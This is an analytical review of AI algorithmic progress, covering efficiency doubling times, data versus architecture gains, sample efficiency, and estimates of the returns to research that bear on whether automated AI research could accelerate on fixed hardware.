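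The extrapolation is very long, however. Epoch AI puts the largest LSTM runs at under 10^17 operations, so even the LSTM in the example above, at 10^18, is larger than any of them, and the 2023 scale is about five powers of ten away. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might also scale better. The claim that transformers gain more from scale is better supported than the total. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found the same pattern in speech models, though other studies found that design changes made little difference to scaling.

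### Progress with a fixed training budget

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used in notable training runs grows about 4.1-fold a year. Under that assumption, the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months. If compute were held fixed, the advantage would stop growing. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the mixture-of-experts transformer has a constant twofold advantage. Efficiency gains can therefore look exponential just because they are measured against an old method.

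Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improved about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023 for a budget fixed at 10^16 operations, which is a doubling every two and a half years. For a growing budget, the 3,360-fold gain is a doubling every 11 months.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same comparison for a larger budget, using numbers that apparently come from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold on a budget fixed at 10^18 operations. With the fixed budget, the doubling time is about 13 months instead of about 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single change, the switch to transformers.

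Forethought also argues that the paper understates the effect, because the paper treats the saving from mixture-of-experts networks as a constant factor of 2. Two other studies found that this saving grows with scale, but their estimates differ. One gives a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other gives a factor of 20 at only 10^20.

These results support the view of Chan and colleagues that past estimates of r are probably too high for fixed hardware, but they do not show that new methods would be rare or weak. If hardware stopped growing tomorrow, developers would still have far more compute than anyone had in 2017, and a new method as good as the transformer could produce a very large gain at that scale. Forethought adds that large amounts of compute may make some methods useful for the first time, so researchers could have more left to discover if an acceleration begins with more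 compute. This is possible, but it cannot be tested against past records because nobody has yet trained models at those scales.

A stronger objection is that, as Ho observes in his Epoch AI article, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain this, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, has probably contributed too. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scales, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

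### The share due to better data

Most estimates of efficiency count better training data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that data accounts for most of the gain. Llama 2 was trained mainly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which its developers designed to raise benchmark scores. Some of Qwen3's apparent efficiency therefore comes from a closer match between its training data and the tests.

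Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained many combinations of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations for each. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not comparable between models trained on different texts. Over the six years, better datasets reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

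The modest saving from model designs fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the transformer since 2017 have helped little at small scales. Changing both the data and the design improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the period, which is again less than the two separate savings multiplied together (12.0 times 3.7, or 44-fold). At that rate efficiency doubles every 18 months, much more slowly than in the estimates from published models. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to capture many of the gains from better designs, some of which mainly make very large training runs possible.

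But better data may help less at larger scales. Patel and Han point out that poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same material many times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at small scales, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If this is right, the 12-fold saving would be smaller for a leading company's models.

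Better data still matters when hardware is fixed, because a company can improve its data without buying machines for a larger training run. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers would be well suited to this work, since they could change a dataset, train a model on it and see whether the model improves. But each test uses experiment compute. Most of the datasets in the study are also selections from the same archive of web pages, so researchers can improve the selection only so far. Further gains would require new data, such as text written by experts or by AI systems, which the study did not test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but probably not stop it.

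## How much less data it takes to train a neural network

Better data can reduce the computation that training requires, but good data can also run out. Improving sample efficiency, so that a system learns from fewer examples or interactions, does not always save computation, because

training computation = number of samples × computation per sample

A new method saves computation only if it cuts the number of samples by a larger factor than it raises the computation per sample.

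*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) describes a case where this condition probably failed. Researchers changed the settings of Rainbow, a 2017 program that learns to play Atari video games, so that it updated its neural network more often for each frame of play. It then needed less than a tenth as many frames to reach the same score, but one version used up to 32 times as much computation per frame. If that version needed exactly a tenth as many frames, its training took up to about three times as much computation overall.

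On a fixed stock of machines, such a trade makes sense only when samples are scarce or hard to produce. A robot that learns by trial and error collects samples in real time and can break. Frames of a simulated game, by contrast, cost almost nothing, and Dorner mentions a training system that processed a billion of them for $25. Some samples take a lot of computation to produce, for example when a language model must write a whole program at each attempt. Needing fewer attempts could then save computation, even if the model uses more of it to learn from each one.

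### Reinforcement learning up to 2020

Dorner defined sample efficiency in reinforcement learning as 1/S, where S is the number of frames of practice a system needs to reach a fixed score. Dorner read S off the learning curves in published papers and fitted an exponential trend to the best value at each publication date. For Atari, the score is the median across 57 games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional tester with about two hours of practice gets 100%.

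| Task | Average doubling time | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 13 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| Simulated robots, exact positions as input | 11 months | 5 months | 24 months |
| Simulated robots, images as input | 5 months | 4 months | 9 months |

Each figure depends on the target score as well as the task. For a one-legged robot learning to hop, efficiency doubled every 24 months for a target score of 1,000 and every 8 months for 3,000.

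Some of this progress came from a change in researchers' goals. Developers of early Atari programs wanted the highest final score and had little reason to save frames. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects went from training on 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. In 2019, researchers set two records for learning from very few frames, but both used an existing algorithm, Rainbow, with different settings. Dorner warns that such tuning has diminishing returns and often does not carry over to new tasks.

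The trends cannot continue for long either. On one walking task, the fitted line implies that within six and a half years a robot would learn to walk from a single frame, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible.

### The Atari 100k record

Since then, many researchers have used a benchmark called Atari 100k. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), it covers 26 games and allows 400,000 frames of practice on each, just under two hours at normal speed. The benchmark fixes the number of frames and measures the score, the reverse of Dorner's measure. Without full learning curves, researchers can't tell how many fewer frames a higher-scoring method would need to match an earlier score, so they can't calculate a doubling time from the benchmark.

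The table shows scores listed in *DyMoDreamer* (2025) for several systems that learn a model of the game and practise inside it.

| System | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125% | 49% |
| STORM | 2023 | 127% | 58% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% |
| OC-STORM | 2025 | 135% | 44% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |

A few games with very high scores pull the mean up, which is why DIAMOND has a higher mean than DreamerV3 but a lower median. All five systems beat the human tester on average, but each falls short in at least half of the games. On Alien, the best result in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) is only 15% of the way from random play to the human score, compared with 10% for a system from 2022.

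Progress is also uneven across games. In *NASDAQ* (2026), an enhanced version of Rainbow scored 12,422 on Battle Zone, while the paper's new method scored 4,880. The new method did better on Boxing, scoring 75 to Rainbow's 28.

EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that isn't in the table, held the overall record in mid-2025. It searches through possible future moves before every action. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* leaves it out of the main comparison because the paper's own system does no such search. The benchmark limits how much a system can practice but not how much computation it uses, so a developer can raise the score by searching further or by training several networks. The score also doesn't reflect savings in computation. The paper's system performed about as well overall as DIAMOND and was more efficient to train, which matters more on fixed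 hardware than a few extra points.

### Language models with little text and ample compute

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pre-training compute grows 4-fold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%. The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested this with more than 400 models, some trained on the same data up to 1,500 times. The first four or so passes were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text. Up to that point, a developer can use less data with almost no extra computation, because training on one page four times takes as much computation as training on four pages once.

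Further passes over the data help less and eventually make the model worse, because it starts to memorise its training text. Kim and colleagues studied how to avoid this when training on only 200 million tokens. They found that large models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

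One paper measured data savings by how much text an ordinary training method would need to match each result. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay reduced the text needed by a factor of 2.1, and an ensemble of five such models reduced it by a factor of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

Training the ensemble took about 11,000 times as much computation as a single pass through the text by a model of the usual size, if each of its five models went through the text 16 times, as the paper's rule of thumb for ensembles implies. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data gives a usual size of about 10 million parameters, and each of the five models is 140 times larger. Only part of the extra computation produced the 3.75-fold saving in data, because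 the baseline method also uses large models and repeated passes.

Q Labs, an AI research company, runs a contest on the same problem called NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The organisers calculate the data saved from the number of tokens a set of reference models needed to reach the same loss. Some tracks limit compute, and an hour on the permitted machine provides 100 times the compute of the one-pass reference run, according to the Q Labs rules. The starting entry for the one-hour track took 47 minutes, or about 78 times the compute, and matched the loss of a reference model trained on about 390 million tokens. It therefore needed 3.9 times less data, but training a model of the same size as the reference on 3.9 times as much new text would have taken only 3.9 times the compute.

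The savings are larger when computation is unlimited. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold saving in data from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. Three months later, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) described a way to build an ensemble with less computation. The method saves a copy of a model after every two passes through the text, then continues training from it, rather than training every model from scratch. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before, and a final step sets how much weight each copy gets.

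| Method | Unique tokens | Total passes, all models | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 8 | 2.1 times |
| Ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | About 80 | 3.75 times |
| Ensemble of eight (Mandal and colleagues' baseline) | 100 million | 256 | 10 times |
| q0 | 100 million | 56 | 10 times |
| q0 | 100 million | 256 | 12 times |
| q0, larger version | 100 million | 960 | 12.9 times |

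The first two rows aren't comparable with the rest, because Kim and colleagues measured savings against a carefully tuned method that already repeats its data. Returns diminish quickly in the last three rows. Going from 56 passes to 960, a 17-fold increase, raises the saving by only 29%.

At 256 passes, q0 processes about 21 times as many tokens as a model that reads 1.2 billion tokens once. It also sends each token through ten of its 30 layers five times, which more than doubles the computation per token. In total, q0 uses roughly 50 times as much computation as a network of the same size that reads 12 times as much text once and does not repeat layers. A company with fixed hardware would therefore do worse with q0 wherever it could get more text of the same quality.

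When no more text is available, q0 is an improvement because it matches the ensemble of eight with 56 passes instead of 256. Computation falls by less than the number of passes does, because q0 repeats the ten layers throughout training, while the baseline repeats them only in the second half, and q0 also has to compare each copy with its predecessor. Allowing for both, the baseline needs roughly 2.6 times as much computation as q0 to reach the same result on the same data.

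Ensembles also take more compute to run. The best q0 result combines 128 copies, although 16 do almost as well. An AI company that used 16 copies for each automated researcher could run only a sixteenth as many researchers. Distillation may solve this. Kim and colleagues trained a single small model on text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage while taking an eighth of the compute to run. Mandal and colleagues suggest doing the same with q0 but have not tried it.

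The same methods seem to help with specialised data. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of models trained this way did better on maths tests than a single model trained on all 73 billion available tokens, which they call a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the single model was trained with its original developers' settings, and using smaller batches of text alone produced about 40% of the ensemble's gain over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens.

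### Why image recognition looks different

In image recognition, better methods mostly reduced the need for compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to the results of about a hundred models, with separate terms for how efficiently methods used compute and images. Each year, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.7 and the number of images by about 1.5. The estimate for images is so uncertain that methods may not have become any better at using them. In every comparison between well-known models, savings in compute explained at least four times as much of the improvement as savings in data.

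This is consistent with the results for games and text. Researchers who work on Atari 100k or enter Slowrun have to save data and can use extra computation to do it, whereas most of the models Erdil and Besiroglu studied came from researchers who weren't trying to save data. The estimate for data is also weak, because many models used the same set of images, so it is hard to tell what effect more images would have had. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about the likely size of each effect to get stable results.

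For a company with fixed hardware, past progress in image recognition is more encouraging than progress in data-limited training. Most of the gains in image recognition free up computing power, while much of the progress in data-limited training would require more of it.

### Whether doubling times have shrunk

No series of sample-efficiency measurements is long enough to show that doubling times are getting shorter. Dorner's Atari data cover about five years, and nobody improved on the 2018 record in the last two. When the target is the score of C51, a program from 2017, the record changed only once in three years, so the estimated doubling time ranges from 1.2 to 43 months, depending on how the trend line treats periods without progress. The fastest trends, for robots that learn from images, are based on little more than two years of results.

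The image-recognition series is longer, but Erdil and Besiroglu had too few data to estimate a changing rate of progress, so they assumed a constant one. They say their results are not evidence that the rate was constant.

Slowrun is only months old, but its progress so far has slowed, which is some evidence against compounding. Entrants reached a tenfold gain in data efficiency, more than three doublings, within a few weeks, while the rise to 12.9 by June was only about a third of a doubling. The early gains came largely from ensembles, which researchers had used in other fields for decades, so the slowdown may only mean that entrants had run out of known ideas to apply.

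### Could a shortage of data slow self-improvement?

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills people learn on the job, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. Much of this experience is unrecorded, so an AI system cannot learn from it, however efficient the system is. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He expects that collecting enough material would take months, that the first attempt to learn from it would fail, and that many such delays would stretch out an acceleration in AI research by several years.

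AI systems improving software on fixed hardware would need to learn research skills, but not chipmaking. Learning those skills takes data, and the usual reply is that AI systems can produce much of it themselves. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems, attempt them and keep only the answers that pass an automatic check. Programs are similarly easy to test, so AI research is one of the easier fields to generate practice material for. Tom Davidson of Forethought adds that much better sample efficiency must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. If AI systems learned as efficiently as people, they would need far fewer examples from human experts.

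Automatic checks work less well for judging which research directions are promising, because finding out may take months. People also still build many of the practice tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes these tasks for leading AI developers, says a shortage of human experts limits how fast it can work. For example, it needs security testers to help train models to resist malicious instructions, and few people are qualified for that work.

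Generating data also takes compute. The article mentions guesses that AI companies already spend around 20% of their compute on it. It also cites AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of practice against itself, but a short training time can involve an enormous amount of practice. Dorner lists a related system, MuZero, that in 12 hours trained on 20 billion frames of Atari, or more than ten years of play. When hardware is fixed, machines that are generating practice data can't be used for experiments.

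But fixed hardware would make the shortage of text less severe. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times as much compute should train on about twice as much data. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, the text needed grows about 3.5-fold a year. With hardware fixed, it grows only about 1.7-fold, assuming better methods have the same effect as extra compute. That growth is still much faster than the web's 3% a year, so a software-driven acceleration would eventually need generated data or better sample efficiency.

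## Estimating the returns to research from past records

Estimating r, the returns to research effort, requires a record of how much efficiency rose and a record of the effort behind it. Economists have compared the two for computer chips, crop yields, medicine and whole economies. The standard reference is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), and the estimates for software build on it.

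### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Suppose the efficiency of a type of software grows by 40% a year while the number of researchers grows by 20%. Dividing 40 by 20 gives a quick estimate of 2 for r. Counting in doublings is more exact. Efficiency doubles every 2.06 years and the number of researchers doubles every 3.8 years, so each doubling of researchers comes with about 1.85 doublings of efficiency.

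This division follows from the Jones equation, in which the growth rate of software is c × A^(−β) × E^λ. If that rate stays constant while A and E both grow, the rising difficulty must exactly offset the extra researchers:

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

Rearranging gives λ/β, or r, as the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E.

Bloom and colleagues used a closely related method. They assumed that λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and measured how far growth per researcher had fallen. In the example, efficiency grows by a factor of 29 over ten years and the number of researchers by a factor of 6.2. Efficiency still grows by 40% a year, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 6.2. β is then log(6.2)/log(29), or 0.54, and r is 1/0.54, which is again 1.85.

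For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues found a β of about 3.1, so r is about 0.32. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that between 1948 and 2014 productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a similar r of 0.27.

Dividing the growth rates gives a misleading r when growth is not steady. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1. The number of researchers grows by 5% a year, but efficiency starts by growing at 30%. In the Jones equation, efficiency growth then slows very gradually towards 5% a year. After ten years efficiency has risen 4.9-fold and the number of researchers 1.65-fold, and dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 3.2. A forecaster who trusted that figure would expect automation to bring rapid acceleration, but with a true r of 1 it would bring only exponential growth.

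The error lasts longer when λ is smaller or effort grows more slowly. In this example, the gap between the doubling time and its long-run value halves every 14 years. If λ were 0.5, it would halve every 28 years. Division is therefore least reliable in fields where effort grows slowly or where extra effort makes little immediate difference.

### Fitting the whole record

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fit the Jones equation to the data instead. Between any two dates, its exact solution is

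A₂^β − A₁^β = β × c × (E^λ added up over the time between them)

If λ and β are both 1, the gain in efficiency is proportional to the number of researcher-years. In general, λ, β and c are all unknown, and each pair of successive measurements of A gives one equation. A fit therefore needs at least four measurements, and many more in practice because progress is erratic.

With a long record, they use maximum likelihood, which picks the values of λ and β that make the record most probable. Their model allows for random fluctuations and, in chess, for sudden jumps. When the record is short, they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a very wide range of values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

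Even a long record may not be enough to tell λ and β apart. The US figures cover 67 years, but productivity and research effort rose so closely together that, for this purpose, the record is equivalent to only about three independent data points. The fit gives an r of about 0.25, but it cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, though their confidence that research drives productivity comes from something other than these data.

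### Stockfish, the best-measured case

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had far better data for Stockfish than for most other fields, where they had only one average growth rate. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a public platform that spreads the test games over many computers and logs the number of tests completed each day. They also estimate how many rating points each new version gains. Together, these sources provide a daily record of effort and 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2024.

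The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23% a year) gives 2.4. The two estimates differ because of the slow adjustment described above. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. At the fitted λ, the doubling time would take about eight years to close half the gap to its long-run value, and the record covers only eleven years.

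Taken at face value, an r of 0.83 means that doubling times would lengthen slowly under full automation. Each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last, so after a thousandfold gain the next doubling would take 1.8 times as long as the first. Epoch AI describes the result as weak evidence against runaway software progress, and gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for other fields. The margin of error is large enough that r could still be above 1.

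The estimate also depends on how many rating points a doubling of computation is worth. The fit uses about 99 points, based on a formula from Stockfish's developers. If a doubling is worth fewer points, r is proportionally higher.

| Rating points per doubling of computation | r |
|---|---|
| 126 | 0.65 |
| 99 (used in the fit) | 0.83 |
| 70 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 1.64 |

The matches between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 offer a check. Five doublings of computation made up for a gap of 631 points, or 126 points per doubling, which puts r at about 0.65. The matches used very fast games, so the figure could differ for slower ones.

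Testing is also an unusual measure of effort, since a project with more computers can run more tests without more people or ideas. Part of the estimated return to testing is therefore a return to computing power. On fixed hardware, the number of tests could grow only if each test used less compute.

It is also uncertain whether the extra tests caused the progress. The link between the two is statistically significant, but a model in which testing has no effect predicts the last fifth of the record almost as well as one in which it does. Volunteers may also run more tests when the engine looks promising, and the fit does not correct for this.

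### Four fields with one growth rate each

For the other fields, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho counted the people who had written relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic research. The table shows their estimates, with doubling times for the number of authors calculated from the results of simple division. The Stockfish interval is approximated from its standard error.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effort | r by simple division | Fitted r | 90% interval |
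|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 55% a year | Tests: 23% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | Doubles every 6.3 years | Authors double every 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers | Doubles every 2 years | Authors double every 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Computer vision | Doubles every 9 months | Authors double every 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
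| Reinforcement learning (sample efficiency) | Doubles every 11 months | Authors double every 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |

SAT solvers have the highest estimate and the only interval wholly above 1, but their efficiency figure has the weakest support in the table. The two-year doubling time is inferred from the finding by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

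Linear programming's efficiency doubled only every 6.3 years, but its number of authors grew even more slowly, so the central estimate of r is slightly above 1. Slow progress therefore does not by itself mean low returns. Computer vision improved about eight times as fast, but its r is only slightly higher because its research community was growing so quickly.

In three of the four fields with author counts, the fitted value is close to the result of simple division. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because each fit rests on a single average growth rate and starts from assumptions that treat steady growth as typical. Using the long record for chess cut the estimate by about two-thirds, and without a similar record for computer vision, nobody can tell whether the same would happen there.

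These data constrain λ on its own even less. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. If r is above 1, λ helps determine how quickly doubling times shrink, so the data barely narrow down the pace of any acceleration.

### Estimates for AI research

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are:

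- computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09
- reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71
- language models, 1.07 to 3.21

Chan and colleagues list the intervals without naming the areas. Ho and Whitfill say the interval for language models lies above 1, which identifies it as the third. The other two intervals follow the order in which they discuss the areas.

The result for language models is the most direct statistical evidence for acceleration, since companies are using language models to automate research. But Ho and Whitfill consider their data weak, because they had only one average rate of efficiency growth and had to assume it was constant. The arrival of models that reason at length before answering may have sped up progress.

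Eth and Davidson also concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. They put the most weight on language models and considered two measures of their progress:

- Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, which they consider too slow because it leaves out post-training.
- The cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, which they consider too fast because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed.

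One estimate is that the efficiency of both training and running models doubles every six months. At that rate, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1 as long as research effort takes more than six months to double.

Eth and Davidson add that new capabilities may have mattered even more than efficiency, which would make their estimate of progress too low. Other software has a more mixed record. They cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, in which nearly half of the classes saw essentially no improvement on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. If AI research moved to a very different kind of system, its past returns might be a poor guide to future ones.

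### What counts as research effort

Author counts miss people who train models at AI companies but do not publish. This does not affect the estimate of r if the number of missing researchers grows at the same rate as the rest, because r depends on how fast effort grows, not on its level. If their number grows faster, the estimate is too high. For example, if total effort in computer vision doubled every 9 months instead of every 13, r would be 1 instead of 1.45.

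The average quality of researchers can also change. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the number of people working on language models has roughly tripled each year, but that their average quality has fallen, so effective labour has only doubled. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, dividing its growth rate by that of headcount gives an r of about 0.95, while dividing by that of effective labour gives 1.5. Both labour growth rates are guesses, and whether r is above or below 1 depends on which one is used.

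Researchers also use ideas from other fields. The transformer uses residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer of the network and owe much to research on computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves that work out. Bloom and colleagues met the same problem when they considered studying the falling price of light. They gave up because they could not assemble a record of all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

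Ho and Whitfill think estimates of r based on company data are probably too low, because companies also use ideas from universities. Staff and computing power have grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r. But Ho and Whitfill add that academic ideas may not work at the scale at which leading companies train their models, in which case university research should count for less.

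Growth in compute is a more serious problem, because an estimate that counts only people attributes to them the progress that came from extra compute. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate using both OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, and its spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. If training efficiency triples each year, r is about 0.96.

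The table applies the same figures for staff and compute to three other estimates of progress in language models. The last column shows the effective return when the number of researchers increases but compute does not. Each value in it is a third of the figure beside it, because staff have a third of the weight.

| Rate of efficiency progress | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | Effective return with compute fixed |
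|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 8 months (pre-training) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Doubles every 6 months (Eth and Davidson) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Grows 10-fold a year (Ho's guess, including post-training) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

With compute fixed, even the fastest rate gives a return below 1. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to their estimates based on author counts, and all three central values also fall below 1.

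The size of this reduction is open to dispute. Ho and Whitfill assume that compute's share of spending shows how much it contributes to progress, an assumption that holds only under competitive conditions. Davidson separately argues that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies can run no more experiments of this kind than before. If he is right, growing compute explains less of the past progress and researchers' work explains more.

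### What counts as progress

Most estimates of progress in language models cover only pre-training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single post-training improvement often had the same effect on particular tasks as a fivefold increase in training compute. Company headcounts include the people who find such improvements, so estimates of r that use headcounts but omit these gains are too low. The bias is less clear with author counts, because a narrow count may also leave out the people behind the gains.

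A more basic problem is that the growth model's threshold of 1 applies to how efficiently automated researchers can be run, and none of the estimates for AI measures this. Epoch AI points out that the computer vision data cover training efficiency and the reinforcement learning data cover sample efficiency.

The threshold can be adjusted if we know how many doublings of research labour, m, have the same effect as one doubling of training efficiency. E then grows as A^m, and doubling times shrink when r is above 1/m. An r above 0.5 is enough if m is 2, but if m is 0.5, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

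Davidson cites small machine-learning experiments that suggest an m of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. The productivity studies, for instance, compare people, and nobody knows whether better training produces similar differences between AI researchers. Chan and colleagues use an m of 1 in their calculation.

### Adjusting the estimate for fixed hardware

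The central value of 1.2 in Forethought's simulation comes from several such corrections. Davidson explained them in an exchange with Greenblatt, starting with the estimate for computer vision because he considered its data the best available.

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | Starting value | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | Multiply by 2 | 2.8 |
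| Post-training adds further gains | Multiply by about 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Reduce by a quarter | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | Multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish faster as software improves | Subtract 0.5 | 1.2 |

The multiplication by 9/16 is an attempt to remove gains that depended on growing hardware. Davidson assumes that Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time for image recognition includes such gains, and that Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, measured at a fixed score, is the rate that fixed hardware would allow:

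3 × 9/16 ≈ 1.7

This attributes the whole difference between the two studies to hardware, although they also used different methods and covered different years. Erdil and Besiroglu's 80% interval, about 5 to 15 months, nearly reaches 16 months, so chance could explain much of the difference. The AlexNet record also holds the score fixed rather than the compute budget, since later programs matched AlexNet's score with far less computation.

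Language models allow a closer comparison, because Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress for both a fixed and a growing training budget. Their doubling times, about 30 months with a fixed budget and 11 months with a growing one, would reduce Davidson's figure of 3 to about 1.1. Forethought's figures for a larger budget, 13 months and 7 months, would reduce it to about 1.6. After Davidson's last step, r would be 0.6 using Gundlach and colleagues' figures and 1.1 using Forethought's.

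Without the two upward adjustments, for capability and post-training, the 9/16 hardware correction lowers the original estimate for computer vision to about 0.8. So r stays above 1 after the correction only because of those adjustments, which together nearly triple the starting value. Davidson chose the size of both by judgement, and the evidence for them is thin.

Davidson's reduction for experiment compute is also a judgement, and it is smaller than Ho and Whitfill's. If he divided his r of 4 by three instead of cutting it by a quarter, r would fall to 1.3 at that step and to 0.75 after the hardware correction.

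For the last step, Davidson assumes that software can become about 10 billion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits, and that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold gain. Subtracting 0.5 allows for about three tenfold gains before AI systems take over the research. Greenblatt expects r to hold up for longer and then fall more abruptly, partly because of how progress in computer chips slowed. In that case, r would fall less before AI systems take over and would be closer to 1.7 when they do.

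Davidson's final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wider than Ho and Whitfill's interval for any of the three areas of AI.

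## Can more researchers make up for fixed compute?

Fixed hardware lowers the returns to research, but estimates of how much differ widely. Davidson reduced his estimate of these returns, r, by a quarter to allow for experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill made a two-thirds reduction. The right figure depends on how well extra researchers can replace experiments, and on whether better software reduces the compute that experiments need.

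### Giving compute a share of the work

The simplest way to add experiment compute, X, to the Jones equation is a Cobb–Douglas form, in which labour has a constant share s and compute has the rest:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × (E^s × X^(1−s))^λ

The term in brackets is the combined research input. If s is 0.5, doubling both labour and compute doubles this input, while doubling labour alone raises it by about 41%. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A while X stays constant, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(sλ−β). Doubling times then shrink only if sλ exceeds β. With the values Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, labour's share s must exceed 1.01/1.40, or about 0.72.

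| Labour's share, s | sλ | Next doubling time, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 76% as long |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 93% as long |
| 0.72 | 1.01 | The same |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 24% longer |
| 0.33 | 0.47 | 46% longer |

Economists usually infer s from labour's share of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, less than half the required 0.72. The inference fails if companies spend for reasons other than current research, such as stockpiling chips for later.

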